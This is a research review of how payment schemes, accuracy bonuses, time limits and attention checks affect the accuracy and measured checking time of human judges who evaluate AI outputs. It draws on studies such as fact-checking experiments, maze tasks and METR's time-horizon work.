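The idea of an effort-responsive task, one on which trying harder raises accuracy, largely reconciles these findings. On other tasks, a bonus may change how long people work but can't do much for their answers. Camerer and Hogarth had suggested a similar idea for laboratory experiments, and Ho and colleagues examined it on four kinds of crowd work. They used time spent as a proxy for effort and checked whether slower workers did better without a bonus.

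| Task | Link between time and quality without a bonus | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 0.42 more typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers than under any of the other pay schemes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant link | No significant gain |
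| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No significant link | No significant gain |

Bonuses probably failed to improve accuracy on the two transcription tasks for different reasons. Workers already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. On the speech clips they got only 75.4% right, but Ho and colleagues tried three thresholds with 400 workers and none helped, so the workers seem to have reached the limit of what they could make out.

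Comparing fast and slow workers is an easy way to test whether effort improves accuracy, but it can mislead. Conscientious people may both take longer and know more, which would make effort seem to matter more than it does, while skilled people may finish quickly, which would make it seem to matter less. In oversight studies, different judges may also see different items. Hard items take longer and produce more errors, so more time can go with lower accuracy even if every judge would do better with another minute. The comparison therefore has to be between judges who worked on the same items, as it was in Ho's experiments.

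A bonus may also fail on tasks where trying harder would improve the work. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. More care should have helped, but neither a bonus nor extra pay per face improved quality. Showing workers the correct answers to some items did improve it, which suggests that many hadn't realised what they were getting wrong.

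To catch an error, a worker has to look closely at the part that contains it and then recognise it. Effort mainly affects the first step. Almost anyone who looks straight at a typo will recognise it, so finding typos depends mostly on looking closely. A worker who plays a five-second speech clip once has heard all of it, so catching an error in it depends on recognising it.

Suppose a bonus raises the chance that judges examine the faulty step in an argument from 50% to 80%. If they recognise the fault 90% of the time when they examine it, the share of judges who find the fault rises from 45% to 72%. If they recognise it only 20% of the time, the share rises from 10% to 16%. The bonus has the same effect on effort in both cases, but with one faulty argument per judge, a standard experiment would need about 50 judges in each pay group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first gain, and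 about 490 to detect the second. A small study that finds no effect of pay on a hard judging task therefore doesn't show that the judges were already doing their best.

### Paying people to spot false scientific claims

Paying members of the public to judge scientific claims is the closest case to AI oversight that doesn't involve AI. For *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (2024), Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues recruited 3,999 UK residents through Prolific. Each person saw one of ten Facebook-style posts about science, half of them valid, and rated its validity on a six-point scale. They had no time limit and could leave the page to search the web. The researchers had chosen unfamiliar posts, so few people would have already known the answer.

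One group received double the participation fee if they judged the post correctly. A second group read that about 7 in 10 earlier participants had answered correctly, and a third group read that their rating would help other people judge the post. The researchers converted the ratings to an accuracy score from 1 to 6, where random answers average 3.5.

| Group | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
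| No added incentive | 3.87 |
| Rating would inform other people | 3.95 |
| Told how earlier participants had done | 4.01 |
| Fee doubled for a correct judgement | 4.22 |

The bonus roughly doubled people's margin over random answering, from 0.37 points to 0.72. Telling participants how others had done produced a smaller gain, and telling them that their rating would inform others produced no significant gain. Some of the improvement may reflect confidence, since a person who was already right could score higher by choosing a more extreme rating. Still, this is good evidence that ordinary judges are less accurate than they could be when their pay doesn't depend on accuracy. An earlier study by Panizza and colleagues, which Ronzani and colleagues cite, also found that payment helped people spot false information on technical subjects beyond their expertise.

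The bonus also increased the share of people who reported comparing the claim with other websites or looking beyond the first search results, but only by four percentage points. People who used these methods scored 0.54 points higher than people who didn't. Even if the methods caused that whole difference, four more people in every hundred using them would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, or 6% of the bonus's effect. Unless people searched in ways they didn't report, most of the effect must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading of the post.

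Of the people offered double pay, 85% still reported using neither method. They had access to the web and a financial reason to use it, so many of their errors may have been avoidable. But the incentive to search was smaller than a full extra fee. If a correct judgement meant choosing the right half of the scale, a guesser already had about an even chance of winning the bonus, so searching could raise expected pay by at most about half a fee. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite work by Horton and Chilton, who found that crowd workers responded to how much a task paid but not to how long it took. Such workers may not notice when a few more minutes of searching would be worth it.

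### From typos to arguments

Whether extra effort helps a judge check a hard claim depends on what the judge can look up. Judges who can search the web, like those in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, are much like Ronzani's participants, because more searching can turn up a source that settles the claim. Pay should therefore affect accuracy on such tasks, and accuracy measured under a flat fee probably understates what judges could do.

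Judges who see only a debate transcript are more like workers transcribing accented speech, because they soon run out of things to check. A bonus should help judges who were skimming but do little for those who had already read everything. Its effect would vary between questions in the same study, because some false arguments contradict themselves and others can be detected only with expert knowledge.

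Judges also get less feedback from the task than proofreaders do. A proofreader who finds a typo on a second read knows that the extra effort helped and can reasonably expect another read to help too, whereas a judge who rereads an argument may feel more certain without being any closer to the truth. The gains from proofreading bonuses may therefore not predict the gains from bonuses for judging, even if judges and proofreaders respond to money in the same way.

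Effort can also make judges less accurate when the material is designed to persuade, because a skilful argument for the wrong answer, unlike a typo, may become more convincing with study. Judges who skim a one-sided consultancy might guess and be right half the time, while those who read every word might believe the consultant. A bonus that led more judges to read closely could therefore lower average accuracy, and someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the extra pay had made judges careless.

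## Do accuracy bonuses make people better at checking AI outputs?

Several experiments have offered judges extra money for being right about an AI's output. In most, overall accuracy rose by a few percentage points at most, but in some, higher stakes made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The results differ partly because some bonuses gave judges little reason to check more carefully, and partly because some experiments were too small to detect a moderate improvement.

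### Doubling fact-checkers' pay

The most informative test is in an appendix to the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. They offered their bonus in three versions of the task: one with no help, one with search results and quotations that the AI selected, and one that added the AI's reasoning and verdict to those materials. In each version, one group earned only the hourly rate, while another could double it by reaching 80% accuracy over at least six ratings. The results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

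Judges working alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). Judges who saw quotations were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who also saw the AI's verdict were right 69.8% of the time without the bonus and slightly less often with it. The comparison between judges working alone is the fairest because both groups took part at the same time, while the assisted bonus groups took part a week later than the groups they were compared with.

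Judges offered a bonus took longer on each sentence in all three versions, but they lost no pay by slowing down because Jain and colleagues paid by the hour.

The bonus may have helped judges on harder sentences, even if the averages don't show it. Where the AI's own verdict was wrong, judges working alone were right 61.4% of the time without the bonus and 67.1% with it (*p* = 0.049). These judges never saw the verdict, so the AI's errors only mark sentences that were harder for people too. Judging from the overall figures, however, accuracy on the other sentences fell from 71.3% to about 70%. It is hard to see why a bonus would help only on harder sentences, since judges also made many mistakes on the easier ones. The result is just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 and is one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

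The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI. The published averages and regression results imply that judges who saw a wrong verdict were right only about 45% of the time, with or without the bonus. Some may have followed the verdict to earn the bonus, because they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Paying for accuracy doesn't help people recognize the AI's mistakes, even though it gives them a reason to look for them.

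The AI's quotations raised accuracy by 6 points among judges without a bonus and by 3.5 points among judges with one. The smaller gain was not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to show that the two gains really differed. If better-motivated judges would have found the same evidence themselves, studies that pay a flat rate will overstate how much AI assistance adds.

### How large an improvement could the experiment have missed?

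Jain and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus groups. The ten groups in the main experiment averaged 72 judges, each of whom made about 36 ratings. They rated 611 sentences, of which 280 counted towards the results above. If the bonus groups were similar, each supplied about

72 × 36 × 280/611 ≈ 1,190 ratings.

With accuracy near 68%, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

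√(2 × 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,190) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is a little over 5 points. This illustrative calculation is optimistic because it treats 36 ratings by one person as if they came from 36 people. A careless judge gets many sentences wrong, so those ratings contain less information than ratings from 36 different people would.

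The regression by Jain and colleagues, which allows for differences between judges, estimates the bonus's effect with a standard error of 0.128 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). At the judges' level of accuracy, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is 7 to 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the bonus's effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8.

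The most effective AI assistance in the study raised accuracy by 6 points. The experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a bonus effect of that size, so the result rules out a very large benefit from the bonus, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

Judges were probably not at the limit of their ability either. They were 74.1% accurate without assistance on the same 280 sentences in a later round, when many had more experience of fact-checking. The researchers had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, so better judges may have been more likely to return. But if practice caused most of the improvement, judges could have avoided many of their earlier errors with more skill, which a bonus could not give them within an hour.

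### What the 80% threshold rewards

The bonus was large, but the average judge would probably miss it. Someone who is right 68% of the time needs luck to score 80%, and is more likely to do so over a few ratings than over many. The table gives illustrative chances of earning the bonus, assuming that all sentences are equally difficult and the ratings are independent.

| Judge's true accuracy | Six ratings (5 must be right) | Fourteen ratings (12 must be right) | Fifteen ratings (12 must be right) |
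|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16% | 2% | 4% |
| 68% | 38% | 13% | 24% |
| 75% | 53% | 28% | 46% |
| 90% | 89% | 84% | 94% |

Judges in the main experiment completed about fourteen ratings an hour. A judge with 68% accuracy would have a 13% chance of the bonus after fourteen ratings, but a 38% chance if they stopped at six. Rounding exaggerates the difference, because 80% of fourteen is 11.2, so the judge needs twelve correct ratings. A fifteenth rating raises the chance to 24%, still well below the chance with six.

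Judges paid by the hour therefore had a financial reason to rate few sentences, even if doing so didn't make them more accurate. Rating six sentences instead of fourteen would also have given them ten minutes per sentence instead of about four. The slower pace in the bonus groups might reflect more careful checking, an attempt to improve their odds of earning the bonus, or both. Few judges would have calculated these probabilities, but they could easily have seen that rating fewer sentences leaves fewer chances to make a mistake.

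The bonus did reward real improvement. Raising true accuracy from 68% to 75% increases the chance of earning it by about 16 percentage points, whether the judge completes six ratings or fourteen, which is worth roughly ten minutes' wages on average. But over fourteen ratings, a judge who is right 55% of the time has almost no chance of earning the bonus, and improving to 68% raises that chance to only 13%. Judges who suspected they were well below the threshold therefore had little reason to try to reach it. Requiring everyone to rate the same number of sentences would have removed the advantage of stopping early, and a lower threshold would have given weaker judges more reason to improve.

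### Prizes that few judges could expect to win

The bonus in the first experiment of *Confirmation bias* was much harder to earn. The researchers recruited 192 Prolific workers to answer four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Workers first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chatbot, and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it got exactly three of each worker's four right.

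Everyone received £18.16 and could earn another £6, but the researchers told only half of the workers about the extra money. To decide who had earned it, they showed GPT-3.5 one of the worker's conversations, told it to imitate that style of questioning, and had it answer 72 similar questions. The worker would earn the £6 if GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points from its usual 75%. Nobody earned it, though one worker's conversations raised the accuracy to 84.9%.

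Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, on the probability workers assigned to the correct answer, or on how much they sided with the chatbot. But the bonus depended little on answering correctly. A worker could answer all four questions correctly and earn no bonus, and had no way of knowing which style of questioning would help a chatbot. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if researchers paid for correct verdicts.

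It was also small, with about 384 final answers from each half of the sample. By the same simple calculation as before, the groups' accuracy would have had to differ by about 9 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers had also excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. This removed the fastest workers from both groups, and they may have been the people whose effort a bonus could most easily have changed.

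More effort could probably have helped some of these workers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In 20 others, they were lucky that the chatbot switched to the correct answer and argued for it. Persistent questioning therefore sometimes helped, but the bonus gave workers no clear reason to keep asking.

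Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test, with 2,784 Prolific workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They paid everyone £1.95 and offered half of the workers another 75 pence for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy.

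The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on the share of errors that workers missed. With about 1,390 people in each group and seven scored answers per person, the experiment could probably have detected a difference of about 2 points, even allowing for similarity among each person's answers. This result is far more precise than Jain and colleagues' result, but the incentive was much weaker. A typical worker had about a one in ten chance of winning the bonus, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, or 4% of the basic fee.

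Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, but the errors the workers missed make that doubtful. They caught 82% of simple typos in numbers, such as two confused digits, and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Many people may have been unable to recognise a conceptual error, but almost anyone who finds the right cell can see that two numbers differ, so some of those who missed a typo had probably not looked closely enough.

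Workers responded more to a few seconds of extra work than to a small chance of winning 75 pence. In another part of the experiment, half of them had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. This half rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer.

### Ten cents per correct answer

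A payment for every correct answer is easier to understand and leaves less to luck. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested one in pilots for *ChatBench*, a study of how people use chatbots to answer questions from a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models. In the first pilot, 100 people earned $5 for about 25 minutes' work, with no bonus. In the second, 60 people earned the same $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30.

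The researchers compared the pilots on three sets of mathematics questions, with three chatbots and three ways of answering: alone, with the chatbot after trying alone first, or with the chatbot from the start. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 combinations, by about 3 percentage points on average. Conversations were also slightly longer.

The result favoured the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, which is weak evidence that it worked. The researchers ran the pilots one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the bonus did nothing, 19 or more comparisons would favour it about 3% of the time, but that figure assumes the comparisons were independent. They weren't, because the same people contributed to several of them. The pilots also had too few participants to have a good chance of detecting a true difference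 smaller than 6 points, so a real gain of 3 points could easily go undetected.

The gain also may not have come from better checking. Chang and colleagues worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, so they examined 66 cases in which someone had been wrong alone and then right with the chatbot. In 63, the new answer was the chatbot's. People had usually improved by accepting correct advice, which is useful but doesn't show that they could spot bad advice.

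### When higher stakes reduce over-reliance

The clearest evidence that pay can reduce over-reliance comes from a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants tried to find the exit of a difficult maze after seeing the exit that a simulated AI had chosen. Each of the 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half saw only the AI's answer, while the rest also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze.

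People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when 50 cents was at stake than when 1 cent was. The estimated difference was 0.93 in log-odds (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). By this estimate, someone who accepted half of the wrong answers at 1 cent would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents, with an interval from about 19% to 40%.

In this task, highlighting the path reduced over-reliance more than raising the reward for a correct answer fiftyfold did. Highlighting had an effect of 2.47 in log-odds, which would take someone from accepting half of the wrong answers to accepting about 8%. Checking a highlighted path is easier than solving the maze, since one only has to look for a place where the path crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried giving the path in words ("left, left, up"), which is tedious to follow, and found no reduction in over-reliance compared with giving no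 explanation.

These participants could recognise an error once they saw it. In another of the experiments, the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Most over-reliance on the AI in the maze tasks therefore came from not checking its answers.

The size of the pay effect may be different in studies that pay everyone the same rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately showed each participant both rates, so some of the difference may be a reaction to the contrast. Crowd workers in earlier experiments similarly worked harder after a raise.

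In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants used an AI's second opinion more appropriately when they were told the largest bonus they could earn and then lost part of it for every wrong answer. Many people dislike losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, so a deduction may produce more effort than an equally large bonus.

The image experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows that people can respond precisely to pay. One group could earn extra only on items where the AI was unsure. They accepted the AI's answer on 10% of those items and on 45% of the others.

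The bonus scheme barely changed overall accuracy, but Holstein and colleagues report a larger gain on images that people usually identify better than the AI does. Accuracy on those images was 57.3% under the scheme, compared with 49.9% under ordinary pay. If the gain is real, the scheme helped most where human judgement is most useful.

However, the size of that gain is doubtful. The analysis gives more weight to people with very high or very low scores, who can easily dominate the result when each person has only about ten images of a given kind. The reported changes on the three kinds of image average to a gain of about 4 points, but the reported overall gain is 1 point. The drop in people's willingness to accept the AI's answer is too large for this problem to explain. But accepting fewer AI answers helps only if people reject the wrong ones, and this group also became less willing to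 accept answers on images where the AI is usually better.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What earned the extra pay | Did judges see the AI's answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, judges working alone | At least 80% accuracy | No | No significant gain in accuracy |
| Jain and colleagues, judges shown a verdict | At least 80% accuracy | Yes | No fall in over-reliance |
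| *Confirmation bias* | Questioning that improved a chatbot's answers | In conversation | No significant effect |
| Beck and colleagues | Finishing in the top 10% | Yes | No meaningful effect |
| Chang and colleagues | Each correct answer | In conversation, for two of three ways of answering | About 3 points more accurate, without random assignment |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Each correct maze | Yes | Less over-reliance |
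| Holstein and colleagues | Solving an image when the AI was unsure | Yes | Much less reliance, little change in accuracy |

The design of the bonus explains some of the pattern. In the maze experiment, a participant who checked one more path knew exactly how much a correct answer would earn. The fact-checkers earned more for another correct rating only if it took them over the threshold. For workers competing to finish in the top 10%, whether a correct answer earned them anything also depended on how everyone else did. Even people who care a lot about money may ignore a bonus when they can't tell whether their next answer will affect it.

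Effort can also help more on some tasks than on others. A patient person can be sure of the way through a maze, but someone who doesn't understand the accounting rule can study an emissions table for ten minutes and still miss the error. Fact-checking falls between the two.

A judge who makes no effort can copy the AI's answer when it is visible, and the incentive to check it shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable. If no AI answer is shown, the same judge has to guess, so almost any honest checking should improve accuracy.

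An accuracy bonus may also reward judges for deferring to the AI instead of checking its answers. On a maze, judges can tell whether the AI is right by tracing the path, so careful checking is more accurate than copying. But in the experiment from *Confirmation bias*, the chatbot was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly, while people who had questioned it at length were right on only 71%. If the researchers had paid for correct answers, a worker who asked each question once and copied the answer would have earned more than the average worker.

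## How does the payment scheme change the measured time per check?

Pay affects how long judges take and how accurate they are, and the cost of checking depends on both. Most studies record the time from when an item appears to when the judge submits a verdict. This includes reading, searching and thinking, but also any time the judge spent answering messages or doing another job in a second tab. It excludes earlier, often unpaid, work such as looking for jobs on the platform or taking an entry quiz.

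### What the clock records

The evaluation group METR rates tasks for AI systems by how long they take skilled people. To see what these times include, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 50 attempts by paid professionals for METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Judges in an oversight study also have to learn a new interface. If the measured time includes this learning, a study with four items per judge will record a longer average time per check than one with forty, even if the checks are equally hard.

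METR's usual timing system also adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. For METR's shortest tasks, which take a few seconds, Kwa and colleagues built a separate web page whose timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer. Ten seconds of overhead would be 7% of the 143 seconds that Jain's fact-checkers averaged per sentence, but half the time of a verdict that takes 20 seconds.

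Idle time is harder to remove because a browser can record that a judge left the page, but not whether they left to look for evidence or to read the news.

### Which way each scheme pushes the time

A piece rate shortens recorded times because judges who finish sooner earn more per hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that harder items lower a worker's effective wage when every item pays the same. Judges therefore gain most by rushing the items that need the most time, so a piece rate can also hide how much longer hard items take to check.

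Hourly pay can lengthen the measured time per check, since judges earn as much for idling as for checking. Jain's judges, who earned an hourly rate, slowed down when offered an accuracy bonus. But Hettiachchi and colleagues note that companies supplying annotators by the hour may set productivity quotas, which reward speed much as a piece rate does.

These effects can be large. The judge in the earlier example, whose time was worth $2.50 an hour, did best by checking for 0 seconds under a piece rate, 40 seconds with a bonus for correct answers, and 80 seconds with that bonus and an equal penalty for wrong answers. Studies that used these three schemes could therefore report different times for the same judge and items.

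A speed bonus pays judges to stop earlier, which reduces the recorded time and usually accuracy as well. Penalizing judges for extra material has a similar effect, as in New York University's debate experiments, which penalized each additional round. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) argue that punishing every error makes workers slow and deliberate. They intentionally had workers label items fast enough that mistakes were expected, then corrected the mistakes statistically.

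A time limit hides how long a willing judge would take. If three judges would need 60, 120 and 240 seconds, a study with a 90-second limit records 60, 90 and 90. The average falls from 140 seconds to 80, and two of the three verdicts come from unfinished checks.

### Error-time curves

Researchers can take the choice of time away from workers and measure accuracy at several imposed limits. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, did this in three steps:

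1. Workers practise, then answer questions with known answers under different time limits, for example 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 16 seconds, in random order. When the time runs out, the page stops accepting input.
2. The researchers calculate the error rate at each limit and fit an S-shaped curve. In one illustration, all 20 answers are wrong at 1 second, 18 are wrong at 2 seconds and none are wrong at 8. They rescale the errors to run from 0 to 1, because someone guessing between two answers is wrong only half the time.
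3. They calculate the area under the curve, which is measured in seconds. A larger area means that people need longer to do the task well. The researchers also find the time at which errors fall to 10%, which they call the effective time, and multiply it by an hourly wage to get a price.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ten common kinds of crowd work. The area was 1.6 seconds for a yes-or-no question about an image, 3.9 seconds for finding a spelling error and 11.7 seconds for looking up an answer online. Its rank correlation with workers' own ordering of the tasks by effort was 0.87. The other measures, including the market price and the time workers took without a limit, all had lower correlations. The method needs about eight workers and costs less than $5 for a task that pays 2 cents.

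When workers had no time limit, the time they took was a poor guide to the time they needed. They spent 10.9 seconds finding a spelling error, but the effective time was 5.5 seconds. Times measured without a limit could also rank two tasks in the wrong order. Workers took slightly longer to type a label for an image than to choose one from 16 options (6.9 seconds against 6.4), but they needed less time to type a correct label (4.2 seconds against 5.0).

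The method needs some changes before it can measure how long it takes to check AI outputs. Many judges never get their errors down to 10%, so that definition gives them no effective time. The area also measures how quickly errors fall to their final level, but not how high that level is. For the judge in the earlier example, the rescaled area is about 58 seconds, and it would be the same if the judge's best possible accuracy were 95% instead of 70%. An oversight study would therefore have to report accuracy at each limit alongside the area.

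A time limit also doesn't make judges use all the time they have. Cheng and colleagues paid a flat $2, which probably mattered little when the limits were a few seconds. But a judge who earns a flat fee and has four minutes to check an argument can still answer after 20 seconds. The curve would then level off where judges stopped trying, as though more time couldn't help them. A bonus for correct answers would make this less likely.

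### Reading timers, exclusions and trimming

Other researchers set a minimum time. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants read an AI's answer to a question about an image, along with its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct without seeing the image. They had to wait long enough to read the explanation at 238 words a minute, an average adult speed, plus 10 seconds for everything else, before they could respond. For a 60-word explanation, the wait was about 25 seconds.

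He and colleagues paid $2 for ten items, plus a bonus that rose by 10 cents for each correct answer and fell by 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "unsure" did not affect the bonus, which could not fall below zero. That floor gives guessing a small advantage over answering "unsure". If it applies only to the final total, someone who guesses on all ten items can expect a bonus of about 12 cents, compared with none for someone who always answers "unsure".

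The timer probably discourages skimming more than the bonus does. Judges have to wait 25 seconds anyway, so reading the explanation requires attention but no extra time, unless they use the wait to do something else.

People who saw only the explanation were right on 59.1% of the everyday-image questions on which they gave a definite answer, and they accepted 60.7% of the AI's wrong answers. Another group, with the same timer and bonus, also saw a score for the quality of the explanation and reached 70.2% accuracy. Much of the first group's error therefore came from missing information, so haste can't explain all of it.

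Researchers also drop very fast participants. *Confirmation bias* replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question. Some researchers drop very long times as well, assuming that the person had left the computer. These choices can change the average more than a change in pay would. If five judges take 10, 30, 60, 90 and 600 seconds, the mean is 158 seconds, but dropping the longest time lowers it to 47.5 seconds.

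| What the researchers do | Average in seconds |
|---|---|
| Keep every time | 158 |
| Impose a 25-second minimum | 161 |
| Drop times under 20 seconds | 195 |
| Drop times over 300 seconds | 48 |
| Drop both | 60 |
| Keep every time and report the median | 60 |
| Keep every time and report the geometric mean | 63 |

The average ranges from 48 to 195 seconds, depending mostly on how one person's time is handled. That person may have taken a break or may have been the only one to search properly for evidence, and a cut-off would exclude them in either case. Dropping fast judges removes people who guessed but also quick, capable readers. It raises the average time and tends to raise measured accuracy too. Statistical corrections can account for rapid guesses without discarding anyone.

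A minimum time raises the average by making fast judges wait. Here it adds only 3 seconds, but if most judges would have answered sooner, the average would mainly reflect the researchers' assumption about reading speed. A study with a reading timer can still measure accuracy, but not how quickly people could have checked the item.

### Paying for success and speed

METR faces a similar problem when it measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It needs to know how long each task takes a person, and it pays people both to succeed and to be quick. Its job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers*, from about the start of 2025, offered $100 an hour. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of $50 times the average number of hours it took people, and the fastest person to complete it earned another $100 times that average. Contractors could take breaks off the clock.

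On a task that takes four hours on average, a contractor earns an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest to succeed. Suppose a contractor is stuck after an hour and thinks that three more hours would give a 20% chance of success. Ignoring the speed bonus, continuing adds $40 in expected pay, or about $13 an hour. Starting a new three-hour task with a 70% chance of earning a $150 success bonus adds $105, or $35 an hour. The contractor can therefore expect to earn more by giving up, even if they could eventually have finished the first task.

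A quick guess can pay even better. If five minutes of work gives a 10% chance of a correct answer, and a correct answer that early would be the fastest, the expected bonus is $60.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. They left failed attempts out of the time estimates. For their main set of tasks, they used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and took the geometric mean of the times for each task. Excluding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, on which people often succeeded less than half the time.

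The size of the bias depends on why people failed. Suppose ten people attempt a task, five succeed after two hours each, and five give up after three. Averaging only the successful attempts gives a task length of two hours, while dividing all 25 hours of work by the five successes gives five hours. The longer estimate is better if people gave up because the task was too hard, but not if they left for better-paid work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adjusts in this direction by treating a low human success rate as a sign that a task is longer. Under that adjustment, people who quit for financial reasons make the task look harder.

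Kwa and colleagues also rated their contractors as if they were AI systems, by finding the task length at which the contractors succeeded half the time. This was about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the incentives made this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these imperfect human results are still a better standard for AI systems than a fixed success rate, because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. But if pay caused many of the failures, that standard would be too easy to meet.

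Skill and familiarity also affect the times. One software fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer of the code 5 minutes, and both solutions were fully acceptable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the current method, says the estimates are probably too long for experts who know the context. METR still asks people to work as quickly as possible and averages only the successes. METR (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the others.

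Averaging the times of only successful attempts would be riskier in an oversight study than in a programming study. A random guess rarely produces a working program, but it produces a correct verdict half the time when there are two possible answers. Half of the rapid guesses would therefore be counted in the average as very fast successes.

### From seconds to cost per correct verdict

The cost of a correct verdict, including the money spent on wrong ones, is

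(seconds per verdict × hourly wage / 3,600) / accuracy.

Under a piece rate, the effective hourly wage is the payment per item multiplied by 3,600 and divided by the seconds taken per item. The seconds cancel out when this wage is used to calculate the cost per correct judgment, which is therefore the payment per item divided by accuracy.

Suppose the judge from the earlier example needs 10 seconds to open each item and submit a verdict. At $12 an hour, the judge checks for another 80 seconds and is right 65% of the time. At a piece rate of 15 cents, the judge checks for only 10 seconds and is right about 53% of the time.

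| | Hourly pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total time per verdict | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Judge's earnings per hour | $12 | $27 |
| Cost per verdict | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| Accuracy | 65% | 53.2% |
| Cost per correct verdict | 46 cents | 28 cents |
| Cost per correct verdict beyond what guessing would give | $2.00 | $4.71 |

The piece rate, like coin flipping, looks cheaper than hourly pay only because most of the correct verdicts come from guessing. Beyond the 50% that a guesser would get right, each correct verdict costs more than twice as much as under hourly pay.

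Researchers could try to offset the hasty checking with a majority vote. If the judges' errors were independent, researchers would need about 37 of the 15-cent verdicts to reach 65% accuracy, at a cost of $5.55 per item. One judge on hourly pay reaches that accuracy for 30 cents per item, or 40 cents if the judge idles for half a minute on each one.

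## What do attention checks catch, and what do they change?

Pay gives judges a reason to be careful, but some will skim or guess however they are paid. Most researchers add checks to identify these judges and drop their answers. The remaining judges' effort depends on what the checks required of them.

### Which kind of low effort does each check detect?

Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko popularised the instruction check in 2009. Their block of instructions included a hidden request to ignore the question below and click on the title instead. Anyone who answered the question had evidently not read the instructions. Dropping those people made the data less noisy, so an experiment of the same size could detect smaller effects.

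Researchers have since added several other checks, and each detects a different kind of low effort.

| Check | Low effort it detects | Low effort it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction check, such as "select Response 2" | Answering without reading the page | Reading the page but skimming the argument |
| Comprehension quiz before the task | Starting without learning the rules | Losing interest later |
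| Gold question | Answering without examining an item of that difficulty | Skimming items harder than the gold ones |
| Repeated item | Answering at random | Giving every item the same answer |
| Timing flag | Answering faster than anyone could read | Doing something else until enough time has passed |
| Log of copying and pasting | Moving text to or from another program | Photographing the screen or retyping the text |

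A judge can pass an instruction check and still skim the argument, because spotting "select Response 2" takes a glance, while finding a false step may take minutes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) paid 424 people £15 an hour, recruiting them from a pool that Prolific had pre-qualified for AI work. The attention checks were simple factual questions and instructions unrelated to the task, and four people failed them. Individual participants answered 43.5% of the real questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the AI model working alone. The high pass rate is good evidence that participants were reading, but weak evidence of how closely they examined a long document or a suspicious transcript.

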